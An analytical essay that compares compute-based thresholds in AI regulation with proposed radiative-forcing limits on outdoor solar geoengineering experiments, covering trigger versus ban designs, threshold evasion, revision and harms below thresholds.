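Published work compares compute thresholds with examples from other fields. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has an appendix comparing compute with uranium. Heim and Koessler point to American pollution rules, under which a thorough ecological risk assessment begins only when a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. Hooker briefly mentions climate policy as an area where precautionary rules need scientific support. A comparison with outdoor experiments has to start from what each limit measures.

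Compute and the mass of material released are both inputs. A team can calculate either one in advance, and an inspector can check it from purchase records and equipment. Radiative forcing is an effect, and nobody can measure it for a small experiment. Its nearest equivalent in AI would be a model's capability or its loss.

Limiting an input requires a factor to convert it into an effect. Published factors for a tonne of sulphur dioxide differ about eightfold. At the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute changes by that much in 14 months. The uncertainty about sulphur dioxide is mostly ignorance about a fixed quantity, so research can narrow it. A tonne released at the same height, place and season will reflect about as much sunlight in 2036 as in 2026, so a mass limit goes out of date only if people change the particles or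 how they release them.

A climate regulator can set the limit in W/m² and publish the equivalent mass for each substance. The corresponding approach for AI is "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it and can measure it only after training.

Loss is another candidate. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model after its first phase of training, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on forcing has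 a similar problem, because both measures track one effect fairly well but miss another that may matter more, which for forcing is ozone damage.

### A trigger or a bar

The thresholds in AI law trigger scrutiny, whereas Parson and Keith's upper limit would bar the activity. A principle from Heim and Koessler helps explain the difference. Cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences, and stricter consequences should require higher thresholds. Compute is too crude to justify a ban at the level of ordinary commercial models. Forcing is a much better guide to global climate risk, so it can support a firmer rule.

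Timing matters even more, because a developer can train a model, keep it on the company's own computers and test it before anyone else uses it. This containment is imperfect, but it lets the regulator examine a model after it crosses the size threshold and before it causes harm. A team that wants to know how the climate responds to a forcing of 0.5 W/m² has to produce that forcing, and much of the harm may have happened by the time there are results. That is a good reason to prefer a bar on the largest outdoor experiments, even if a threshold that triggers further scrutiny is right for AI models.

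Some proposals for regulating AI would also forbid training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Three of the four, led by Scher, Miotti and Aguirre respectively, set two thresholds, much like Parson and Keith's proposal. Training above the lower threshold would require a licence or monitoring, and training above the higher one would be forbidden. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets only a threshold above which training would be forbidden.

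| Proposal | Rules begin | Activity barred | Distance between the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 times |
| Miotti | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 times |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 times |
| Al Ramiah | none given | 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| Parson and Keith | 10⁻⁶ W/m² | 10⁻² W/m² | 10,000 times |

The AI proposals set rules for the range between their limits, while Parson and Keith left the range between theirs without rules. The AI proposals also differ far more on where to set the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would be illegal under two of them and would need only a licence or monitoring under the other two. Al Ramiah's threshold equals the European Union's trigger.

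Pachocki's version is closer to a moratorium with a condition for ending it. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. They can work towards that milestone with models below the limit, and some of what they learn should carry over to larger ones. For solar geoengineering, the equivalent condition would be better knowledge of how the climate responds, which is harder to meet because small experiments cannot provide that knowledge.

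### Numbers chosen before anyone knew the harm

Neither field derived its thresholds from evidence of harm. Hooker finds no justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number in any of the policies that use them. Parson and Keith offered 10⁻⁶ W/m² as an example. All three are round powers of ten, which suggests they were meant as rough figures.

Regulators who don't know how much harm an activity would cause can set a threshold relative to what already exists. Heim and Koessler describe three options for AI: setting the threshold below, at or above the size of the largest current models. The American order set it above them, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. A threshold at 10²⁵ operations covered a handful of models at the time. The lowest option leaves the widest margin of safety but burdens many harmless projects. For outdoor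 experiments, the equivalent starting point is an eruption with no measurable effect on the climate, such as Ruang in 2024.

The outdoor limit has a stronger basis, though, because physics restricts how much a small release can affect the climate. Training compute sets no similar limit on the harm a model could do. A regulator can be confident that 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide will not measurably cool the planet, but cannot rule out with the same confidence that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could help someone make a weapon.

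One objection to setting a limit is that it is circular if nobody yet knows the effects. Regulators of small outdoor tests can answer by bounding the harm beforehand. AI regulators mostly cannot, so they need the weaker reply that their threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. A badly set threshold then leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. If AI thresholds became bans, as in the treaty proposals, the circularity would be a more serious problem than it is for small outdoor experiments.

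### Splitting and hiding

Splitting up a training run is harder than registering one outdoor programme as many tests, because a hundred models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. For the same reason, a worldwide total would make much less sense for training compute than for radiative forcing.

But developers have other ways to divide the work. *Beyond Training* lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model is in use. In each case, some of the capability comes from compute that may not be counted toward the new model's total. The EU AI Act's introductory text addresses part of this problem by counting all compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data.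 British rules for outdoor tests treat a series of linked experiments as one for the same purpose.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the main training run because later stages usually use about 1% as much compute and would be impractical to measure for every adapted version of a model. That advice is now outdated. Continued training of an existing model and one stage of reinforcement learning together made up 85% of the compute reported in *Thomson*, and counting only a model's original training would miss both.

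A developer could also try to hide a training run by spreading the chips over many sites, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the cost of the cheapest suitable hardware at $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The largest run would need about 4,700 sites with 16 advanced chips each. Many companies could afford $1.6 million, but a $3.8 billion purchase is hard to keep secret. The duties in the EU AI Act apply regardless of how a developer arranges the chips, so spreading them out would help only by avoiding detection.

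In both fields, the smallest violations are the hardest to find. This matters more for AI, because better methods keep increasing what a small training run can produce. Scher's low threshold is the easiest to evade, and its supporters would worry more about a single hidden run than supporters of other thresholds would.

### Revising the number

EU law requires the Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. This suggests that a duty to revise a threshold needs a deadline.

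It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous capability then takes less compute. They are also a reason to raise it, because they bring more small developers above any given threshold. Heim and Koessler add that a precautionary threshold should rise as regulators learn that models of a certain size are safe, and that society may become better at coping with a given capability. They rightly object to the law's reference to hardware, since cheaper chips change who can afford a model, not how dangerous it is.

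Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index of several measures. Some models would always qualify for examination, and the number would be predictable enough for a new agency to plan its work. The European Union also uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, an income below 60% of the median.

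A relative threshold would be a mistake for outdoor experiments. If the limit followed the largest recent tests, each large test would allow a larger one, leading to the drift towards deployment that opponents fear. In a year with only tiny tests, regulators would scrutinise harmless ones. Relative thresholds suit AI because the most capable models, whatever their absolute size, have abilities that nobody has had time to study. A test's effect on the climate depends on its radiative forcing in watts per square metre, not on how it ranks against other tests, so a fixed limit with scheduled reviews fits outdoor experiments better.

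The AI treaty proposals with two limits would weaken as developers need less compute for the same capability, a problem that Parson and Keith's proposal does not have. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. Developers could then reach capabilities that the upper limit once blocked, using barely enough compute to need a licence. Better particles could similarly produce more forcing per tonne, but an upper limit in W/m² would still prohibit the same amount of forcing.

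### Harm below the threshold

Models far below any compute threshold can produce toxic text, spread false information or reveal private data from their training. Hooker fears that a focus on larger future models leaves such harms neglected. Heim and Koessler agree that the harms matter but would address them through other rules. They argue that privacy and copyright law should apply to models of every size, and that a system that screens job applicants needs rules against discrimination because of what it does. They think most AI requirements should not depend on compute.

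Parson and Keith's lower limit relies on the same division of labour, which works only if the other rules exist and cover the experiment. The EU directive on environmental impact, for example, probably would not cover it.

Separate thresholds for particular dangers can help, but they need good evidence. The American order's threshold of 10²³ for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one. By the time Hooker wrote, the model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts much about the most specialised biological tools, for which data quality matters more. A separate mass limit for each substance released outdoors is easier to justify, since laboratory work can show how sea salt and sulphur dioxide differ.

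The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold to address dangers that nobody foresaw when the threshold was set. Parson and Keith's proposal has no equivalent. Regulators of outdoor experiments could have a similar power to review a test below the lower limit, for example because it uses an untried catalyst or takes place beside a protected marsh. To keep the limit predictable for everyone else, they should publish the grounds for doing so and decide before the team books its aircraft.
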